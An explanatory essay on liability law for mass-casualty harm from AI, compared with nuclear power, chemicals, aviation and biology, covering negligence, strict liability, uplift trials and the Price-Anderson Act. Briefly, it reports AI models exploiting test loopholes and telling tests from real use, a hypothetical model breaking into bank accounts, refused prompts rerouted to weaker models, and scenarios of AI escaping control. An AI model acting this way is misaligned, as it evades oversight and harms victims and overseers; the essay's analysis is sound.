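# Liability for mass-casualty harm from AI systems, compared with other dual-use technologies

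## What liability law asks when a technology causes mass casualties

Liability law settles who must pay when one party's activity injures another. Nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, firearms, vaccines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) all pose the same difficulty, because societies depend on them and each can injure or kill many people. They are dual-use technologies, meaning that they have large legitimate uses but someone can also use them to cause serious harm. A mass-casualty event kills or seriously injures many people. The number required varies between statutes and bills, including Illinois Senate Bill 3444.

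A technology can cause mass casualties through bad design, bad operation, or deliberate misuse by a third party. If a chemical plant releases a cloud of poison gas, an engineer may have specified a relief valve too small for the tank, the crew may have let a good valve rust, or a saboteur may have opened the valve. The cause matters because it changes who was at fault and who can pay. A saboteur rarely has the money to compensate a town, so the victims look to the companies that made his act possible.

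AI can do harm by all three routes, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In one, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in their containment. This is an accident of operation. In another, a user tells a released model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the company intended. This is closer to a design failure. In the last, a company releases a system without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a worm. This is misuse, but the lack of safeguards may also be a design failure, so the company may be liable for harm from a crime it did not commit.

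### Developers, deployers and users

There are usually several parties between an AI model and a victim. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A deployer uses someone else's model in a product, service or organisation, and the user is the person who types the request. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a developer offers its own chatbot to the public. Some statutes have special rules for frontier models, the most capable ones, which they usually define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

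The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles for the courts, aims to answer several hard questions, including how to divide responsibility along this chain. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives an example in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that shows why the roles matter. A university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would also hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

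### Negligence

In the United States, these questions fall mainly under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges in each state have developed case by case. Its default rule is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, called the plaintiff, must prove four things.

The defendant must have owed a *duty* of care. A company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of death, physical injury or property damage, even without a contract. The law protects people much less against purely financial or emotional harm. Judges sometimes rule that no duty exists because they fear the effect of lawsuits on ordinary commerce. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

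*Breach* means that the defendant did not behave as a reasonably careful person would have. Courts look at expert opinion, precedent and industry custom. A company that broke a safety statute or fell below common industry practice will have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

To prove *causation*, the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct, and not merely the conduct as a whole, led to the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test and its model then injured someone, the plaintiff would have to show that the test would have changed something, perhaps by stopping the release or prompting a further safeguard. This is hard to trace through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan grants the difficulty but points out that courts have often loosened the requirement where a whole class of deserving plaintiffs would otherwise lose, most notably in the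 asbestos cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the act caused the accident.

The last element is *damage*, an actual injury. A reckless company that harms nobody owes nothing under this rule, however lucky it was.

### When a criminal comes in between

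If causation in the ordinary sense were enough for liability, a steelmaker could be liable for stabbings with knives made from its steel. Courts therefore also require a proximate cause, which is one close enough to the harm for the law to hold whoever was behind it responsible. A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime by someone else, that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility.

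A deliberate murder does not always cut off the liability of those whose earlier conduct made it possible, because the risk of such a crime can be what made that conduct careless. Leaving a warehouse's store of poison unlocked is careless because somebody might steal the poison and use it, so it would be odd to excuse the warehouse when somebody does. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern tendency is to let a third party's misuse cut off liability only where the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI developers would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse, since in 2023 several of them gave the White House a written commitment to test their models for it, including ways in which a model might make weapons easier to develop.

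Foreseeability alone does not establish liability, though. The plaintiff must also prove a breach, and a general-purpose model gives criminals much of the same help it gives everyone else. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and he finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for making the lesson available. Judges also sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they mean that liability for it would be unfair, and some have openly protected manufacturers, including gun makers, from claims over predictable misuse. States are likely to reach different answers for AI.

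### Strict liability and abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability dispenses with breach. The defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. American courts apply the rule to abnormally dangerous activities, those whose serious risk remains even with reasonable care; storing explosives in a populated area is the usual example. The leading formulation comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that has no force of its own until a court adopts it. Its section 519, in the text given by vLex's *Section 39 Ultra-Hazardous Activity* (2012), makes a party liable "although he has exercised the utmost care to prevent the harm". Section 520 then lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

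1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. a likelihood that the resulting harm will be great;
3. an inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the unsuitability of the activity to the place where it happens;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A technology is not subject to strict liability just because it could kill many people. Justice Pearson wrote in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.* that the first two factors alone cannot support strict liability. Judges also differ in how they apply the list. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) recounts that judges in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car, disagreed over what the factors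 meant and how each applied to the facts. The company that shipped the chemical was not held strictly liable. The Illinois Courts' note to their jury instructions cites that decision alongside another that refused to treat the manufacture of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, as abnormally dangerous.

The newer Restatement (Third), whose test appears in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, shortens the list. It applies strict liability to an activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when reasonable care is taken, unless the activity is in common usage. Ramakrishnan thinks this exception will weaken the case for strict liability for AI as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. Another obstacle may be larger, because courts have generally applied the rule to those who use or store a dangerous thing and not to those who sell it,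 which would make someone who blasts with dynamite strictly liable but not the dynamite's manufacturer.

Even under strict liability, the plaintiff must still prove causation. When Maine's highest court adopted sections 519 and 520 in a blasting case that Open Casebook reprints, it sent the homeowners back to the trial court because the parties still disputed whether the blasts had damaged the property. It is also uncertain whether strict liability applies when a criminal triggers the harm. Section 522 keeps strict liability in place when the immediate trigger is an animal, a force of nature or another person's carelessness, but leaves open whether it applies to intentional acts, as vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes. The Alaska Supreme Court faced that question after thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage in 1973, and it held the companies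 behind the site liable. In its opinion, which Justia publishes, the court applied an older rule of automatic liability for stored explosives instead of the case-by-case weighing in section 520.

### Three kinds of product defect

Product liability is a separate body of rules that makes makers and sellers liable for harm from defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, as when a single aircraft leaves the factory with a cracked bolt. A design defect affects the whole line, such as a bolt that is too weak for its load in every aircraft of that type. A warning defect is a seller's failure to tell buyers about a danger or how to avoid it.

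Product liability is only partly strict, although lawyers often call it strict. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful its factory was. For a design defect, many courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a safer design was available, which is close to a negligence test. Others apply a stricter test and ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. An AI model that encourages a user to kill has something closer to a design defect than a manufacturing defect, because every copy has the same flaw.

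Most American states have not settled whether software is a product. A federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot is one, but in an early ruling on whether the case could proceed. Even if courts firmly established that software is a product, gaps would remain, because product liability depends on commercial sale or distribution. It would not cover a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally, or one that someone steals and uses.

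### Why very large losses strain liability

All these rules assume that the losing party can pay. A judgment-proof defendant cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the prospect of paying does not fully deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

Figures from Ramakrishnan illustrate the effect. A developer with $5 billion in assets runs a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe with $200 billion in damages, and it can buy one of three safety programmes. In the table below, the third column multiplies the remaining risk by the full $200 billion, and the fourth multiplies it by $5 billion, the most the company can lose.

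| Safety programme | Cost and remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0; 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million; 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million; 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million; 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly the best value for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and removes $800 million of expected harm. But a developer that must pay regardless of the care it took does best to stop at the basic programme, because the next step up would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule reduces this problem by letting developers avoid liability through taking care. That argument is part of the dispute over the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic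 Harm Act. The incentives may get worse after a disaster. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Insurance could close some of the gap. A policy that covered more than the company's own assets would provide money for victims, and the insurer would have a reason to charge careless firms more. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and there are none for a new kind of catastrophe. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026) includes physical harm by autonomous agents among the dangers of AI, but the big settlement it describes is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, an AI developer, agreed to pay in 2025 over copyright. That settlement is a poor guide to what a massacre or an epidemic would cost. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) treats catastrophic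 AI risks as uninsurable. It proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and, for the catastrophic risks, wider use of punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish. Courts would presumably have to award these in smaller cases before any catastrophe, because a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay them.

It is also harder to prove that an AI model contributed to the harm. A criminal may have used several models, search engines and textbooks, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may record what the attacker asked. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, which is the riskier form of release, there may be no record, and an injury can be harder to trace to the model. Some judges also hesitate to impose "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability, even on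 a defendant who was plainly at fault.

### Compensation after harm and regulation before it

Liability applies after harm has occurred, so its effect on safety depends on companies anticipating a judgment that may be years away and may be more than they can pay. Regulators can act earlier by requiring tests, inspecting plants or refusing licences, and they can penalise violations that have hurt nobody, but regulation does not by itself compensate victims.

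Regulation and liability interact. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying one is only evidence of care and does not rule out liability unless the legislature says it does. Liability can also discourage companies from producing the information that regulators most need. A company that studies the dangers of its product creates documents that a plaintiff may later put before a jury, so it may prefer not to look. Ramakrishnan gives this concern great weight because developers know far more about frontier models than anyone else does. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that direct regulation might be premature. He now considers it urgent to regulate before harm occurs, because the dangerous capabilities that were missing then have begun to emerge.

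Suppose a man planning an attack asks a chatbot on a company's website for help. The company is a deployer, and the chatbot runs on a model that another company developed. The chatbot gives him the help he wants, and he kills 120 people.

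## How AI's potential for mass casualties is compared with that of other technologies

How much danger AI adds partly determines whether the law should treat such a company like a nuclear plant operator or a chemistry textbook publisher. The degree of risk and the likely size of the harm are the first two factors in section 520 of the Restatement. People who compare AI with older technologies count the deaths those technologies have caused, look at the maximum frequency of severe accidents that regulators allow, or measure how much AI helps someone plan an attack. Their answers differ widely, mainly because AI has a short history and most of the evidence comes from tests and forecasts.

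### The record of past disasters

Death tolls are uncertain even for disasters decades old. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant killed about 30 people within months, but estimates of later cancer deaths differ widely. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three governments most affected, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. In 2006, Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 deaths across a much larger population. After a pesticide plant released toxic gas in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. Amnesty International estimated that more than 7,000 people died in the first days and 15,000 over the next twenty years.

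Death tolls vary most widely in biology. Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 66 people. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, so many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, its accidental release killed far more people than any other event in the table.

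| Field | Event | Deaths | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months; long-run estimates from 4,000 to 93,000 | Official count; Chernobyl Forum; Greenpeace |
| Nuclear power | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 1 from radiation; more than 2,000 linked to the evacuation | Official count |
| Chemicals | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | 3,787 to more than 22,000 | State government; Amnesty International |
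| Chemicals | Nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13, and a 14th victim years later | Official count |
| Aviation | Runway collision at Tenerife, 1977 | 583 | Official count |
| Aviation | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 2,977, without the hijackers | Official count |
| Explosives | Munitions ship at Halifax, 1917 | About 1,800 | Official count |
| Explosives | Fertiliser cargo at Texas City, 1947 | At least 581 | Official count |
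| Explosives | Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 168 | Official count |
| Biology | Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 | Meselson and colleagues |
| Biology | Influenza of 1977 | About 700,000, if people caused the outbreak | Common estimate; origin disputed |

No known accident or crime in which AI played a decisive part has killed as many people as the events in the table. However, plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over two mass shootings, and AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), real-world exposure to catastrophic AI risks is limited, and the evidence for them comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own,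 obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare disasters, though. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. If AI catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of three every four years, there would still be about a 5% chance of none in a four-year period. Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. Such a record is consistent with both a catastrophe every ten years and one every ten thousand. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when developers release more capable models every few months.

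### Risk targets in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation set a limit on how often a severe accident may happen, and engineers calculate whether a design stays below it. Regulators can therefore judge a design without waiting for a disaster.

In the United States, an aircraft failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would suffer one such kind of failure about once in ten years. The limit applies separately to each of the many ways an aircraft can fail, so the allowance for the whole aircraft is larger. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly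 acceptable below one in a million.

American nuclear regulators use a different measure, the frequency of core damage, which is overheating severe enough to ruin the reactor's fuel. NRC (1997), a paper by the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the objective as one event in 10,000 reactor-years. The United States has about 94 working reactors. If each only just met the objective, the expected number of accidents would be 94 × 0.0001 = 0.0094 a year, or about one every 106 years. For the world's 440 or so reactors, the same calculation gives about one every 23 years.

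The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted badly, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American objective of one per 10,000, which did not apply to the Soviet or Japanese operators. Five events are too few for a precise estimate.

Core damage also does not always cause mass casualties. The meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody because the building around the reactor held. The nuclear industry, which has perhaps the longest experience of calculating such risks, had trouble settling on a number for large releases. The Commission once proposed further study of a stricter guideline of one large radioactive release in a million reactor-years, but its staff concluded that they could not develop the guideline as the Commission had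 framed it (NRC 1998).

### Why AI has no comparable figure

A nuclear engineer calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and its backup generators all fail to start once in a thousand attempts, both will happen together about once in 10,000 years. The engineer can test generators, collect failure records from other plants, and adjust the estimate for the chance that a flood disables all the generators at once.

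Analysts cannot break an AI model down in this way, because it has no components with known failure rates and its behaviour depends on what users ask and which tools they connect to it. Testing the whole model is also becoming less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so testers may miss a dangerous ability until after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

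The older targets mostly leave out misuse. The American nuclear safety goals exclude sabotage, and the aviation limit covers only failures of the aircraft's own systems, so neither covers an attack like that of September 11. Attackers make the risk from AI harder to calculate than the risk of equipment failure, because they can study a model's safeguards and try again after failing. But a figure for AI that excluded them would omit one of the risks that people worry about most.

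AI companies have mostly adopted thresholds based on capabilities rather than probabilities. Each threshold describes something a model could do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the company promises further safeguards once it believes a model can do it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them use capabilities or other measures instead of probabilities.

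Koessler and colleagues want companies to base capability thresholds on risk. A company would first decide how large an increase in the chance of a given harm it could accept, for example a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with a system's help. It would then trace the steps from the model to the harm, work out at what level of ability the risk would exceed that limit, and set its threshold there. Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to rely on the risk figure alone, because current estimates are too unreliable and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the limit, since it determines how much danger the public should bear in exchange for the benefits of AI.

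Until someone sets such a limit, a court cannot ask whether a developer exceeded it, as it might with an aircraft maker. The court has to apply the general standard of reasonable care instead.

### What AI adds to an attacker's ability

Criminals could attack people before AI existed, so the relevant measure is the difference AI makes, which researchers call uplift. Most trials of uplift before *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) were small, and the paper notes that some had only eight to ten participants.

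*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

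Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

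Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. They had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed at the central tasks. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

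The size of the multiplier would also matter in court. If a plaintiff has to prove that AI more likely than not made the difference, they would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Suppose AI raises that chance from 10% to 14%. Of every 14 successful attacks with AI, ten would have succeeded anyway, so the model made the difference in fewer than half. Many American courts have reasoned this way about exposure to toxic substances. The trial's central estimate of 1.4 would fail this test, but the top of its interval would pass. In a real case, though, a chat log showing that the model solved the problem that had stopped the attacker would be better evidence than an average.

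The trial also tested models that are now old. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the results. In one task, only 12 of the 77 AI users succeeded. The original data suggested that 56 had prepared correctly and then mostly failed at the bench, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, so poor lab technique explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. The models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial might find a larger effect.

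iG's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes two trials that Anthropic ran on its own models. In 2024 the company found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance in basic biology procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Bengio and colleagues report that other developers also added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. This is a cautious standard for adding safeguards, and meeting it does not show that a model has given anyone a weapon.

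By September 2026, Anthropic was describing its models as close to or better than experts on some potentially dangerous biological topics. The misuse it has reported involves trained scientists more than novices. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) lists five cases of work that could have supported weapons development. In one, the request came through an intermediary platform. When Claude refused a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to other models with weaker safeguards, which would make any harm harder to trace to one model. The research also had legitimate uses, such as vaccine development, and Anthropic did not show that anyone had made a weapon.

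AI's ability to help with weapons is hard to study more directly. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that researchers who test it or publish on it may break national security laws or treaties. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's view is that AI can lower some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, but its effect on real-world risk remains substantially uncertain because such weapons are difficult to make in practice.

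Cyberattacks leave more evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in real attacks. Their review also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself to new computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power and were less consistent at the other steps, but newer models have long since overtaken both.

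More cyberattacks would not necessarily mean more deaths. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, but the damage was overwhelmingly financial. To kill many people, an attacker would have to disable something physical, such as a hospital or a power grid, for long enough. Negligence law protects less against purely financial loss than against physical harm, so AI might cause enormous cyber losses for which few victims could recover damages.

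### Forecasts of an AI-related epidemic

When trials are scarce, forecasters ask experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

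Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests in April 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. That could mean that the risk has increased fivefold, or that the test is a poorer sign of danger than the experts assumed. The trial by Hong and colleagues somewhat supports the second reading, because novices with access to o3 and other models did little better than their peers.

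At 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would occur about once every 67 years on average, compared with once every 106 years for the core-damage accidents that the American objective would allow across all the country's reactors. The epidemic would also, by definition, kill over 100,000 people. But engineers derive the nuclear figure from equipment they can test, whereas the epidemic figure is the median of educated guesses.

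The same experts thought precautions would remove most of the added risk. They estimated the annual chance at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to estimate risk directly from test results. It assumes that AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the rise in probability gives about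 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on a disaster far larger than any terrorist has caused. The report's web summary gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, which implies two million per epidemic.

Experts were more pessimistic in a broader survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continued. This result is a poor guide to mass casualties, because the survey's examples of a catastrophe include more than $100 billion in financial loss as well as more than a million deaths, and its list of risks includes unemployment and environmental harm. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments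 and other bodies that set the rules.

### Whether AI resembles nuclear technology

Some people put AI in the same class as weapons of mass destruction. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability or explanation of how AI could cause extinction.

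Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and prominent sceptics, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model lacks. They would therefore put most defences close to the possible victims, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Kapoor objects in particular to comparisons with nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, and AI does not. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues accept this objection but think nuclear power is still a valid comparison, because a reactor is useful, can fail by accident, and could do more damage than its industry could pay for. They concede that the sources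 and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

The comparison with nuclear reactors is weakest on physical control. A reactor needs fuel that few facilities can make and that inspectors can count. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can monitor in a similar way, but running a finished model takes far fewer, and once a developer publishes the model anyone can copy it for almost nothing. A reactor also stays in one place, so its neighbours know they live near it, emergency services can plan for them, and an insurer can inspect the plant. One factor in Section 520 is whether an activity is unsuitable for the place where it happens, which means little for a model that runs in several countries at once.

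Copying also changes how failures are distributed. If 1,000 plants each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, one fails per year on average. If they fail independently, ten or more fail in the same year only about once in nine million years. By contrast, 1,000 copies of a model might share a flaw that some event triggers once in a thousand years. The average is still one failure a year, but all 1,000 copies fail together. An insurer could cover the first risk from ordinary premiums, but the second could bankrupt it.

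Aircraft of one type share design flaws, as copies of an AI model do. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the whole fleet. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can act faster, correcting or withdrawing every copy within hours, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Whether a developer hosts a model or releases it for download may therefore affect the size of a possible disaster more than any similarity between AI and uranium.

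For deliberate attacks, the best argument against the nuclear comparison is that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment, skill, time and secrecy, and can fail at any point. The sect behind the Tokyo subway attack had money, premises and trained chemists, and still killed far fewer people than it intended. Hong and colleagues' trial did not include acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, so even the participants who succeeded had completed only part of what an attack would require. According to the Greek outlet Enikos (2026), Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk. He expects more danger from models built specifically for biological research.

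*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) answers that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a weak safeguard. The two positions are partly compatible. If an attack has several difficult steps, AI that eases one of them makes little difference to someone still stuck on the others, but it can be decisive for someone who has already managed them. How the average novice performs in a trial may therefore be a poor guide to the danger from a trained biologist with one problem left to solve.

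Those human steps offer less protection if an AI system does the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree sharply about whether AI could permanently escape human control. Some consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch it in time. To escape, a system would have to be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and have access to something important, such as a power grid or a financial network. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary combination of abilities and had shown only rudimentary versions of them in laboratories. Later that year, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

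## Nuclear power: liability without fault, placed on one party and capped

A reactor accident can cost more than the responsible company owns. The main American law addressing this problem is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065. After a severe release of radiation, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Compensation comes first from the plant's own insurance and then from the owners of every large reactor in the country, up to a liability cap. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examined, and other writers have proposed versions of the scheme for AI developers.

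### Why reactor companies wanted a limit

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but they could not buy enough insurance to cover a serious accident. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated the industry, published a study of the harm such an accident could cause. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers were offering $60 million of cover, less than 1% of the property damage in that case.

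Parts suppliers had even more reason to worry than the utilities. A company that sold a pump would earn a modest profit, but it could lose everything it owned if the pump failed and a town had to be abandoned. General Electric was among the companies that testified before Congress in 1957. That year and at later hearings, utilities and suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability.

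Insurers normally set a price by averaging losses over many similar policies, which they could not do for a handful of new reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists four obstacles: catastrophic potential losses, little basis for predicting them, few reactors among which to spread the risk, and little premium income. The insurers formed a pool in which each company took a small share of the risk, so that one accident would not ruin any of them. Even so, the pool would cover no more than $60 million.

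Congress made up most of the difference with public money. The 1957 law limited liability for one accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million. In 1975 Congress began moving the government's share to the industry by requiring the owner of each large reactor to contribute up to $5 million after an accident anywhere in the country. When the 80th large reactor was licensed in 1982, the owners' contributions reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they covered the whole $560 million, so the government's guarantee for large reactors lapsed. In 1988 Congress raised the contribution to $63 million per reactor and required regular adjustments for inflation.

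### Where the money comes from

Each large plant must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies, and the average site pays it about $1.5 million a year. The $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site and does not reset after an accident, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*.

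If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay these retrospective premiums only after an accident. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the scheme, including the 94 in operation and a closed unit at San Onofre in California. Together their owners could owe about $15 billion. If that is not enough, they must pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the cap to about $16.3 billion.

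Owners can pay in instalments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the yearly maximum as $24.7 million per reactor. This limit protects the owners' finances but could delay payments to victims.

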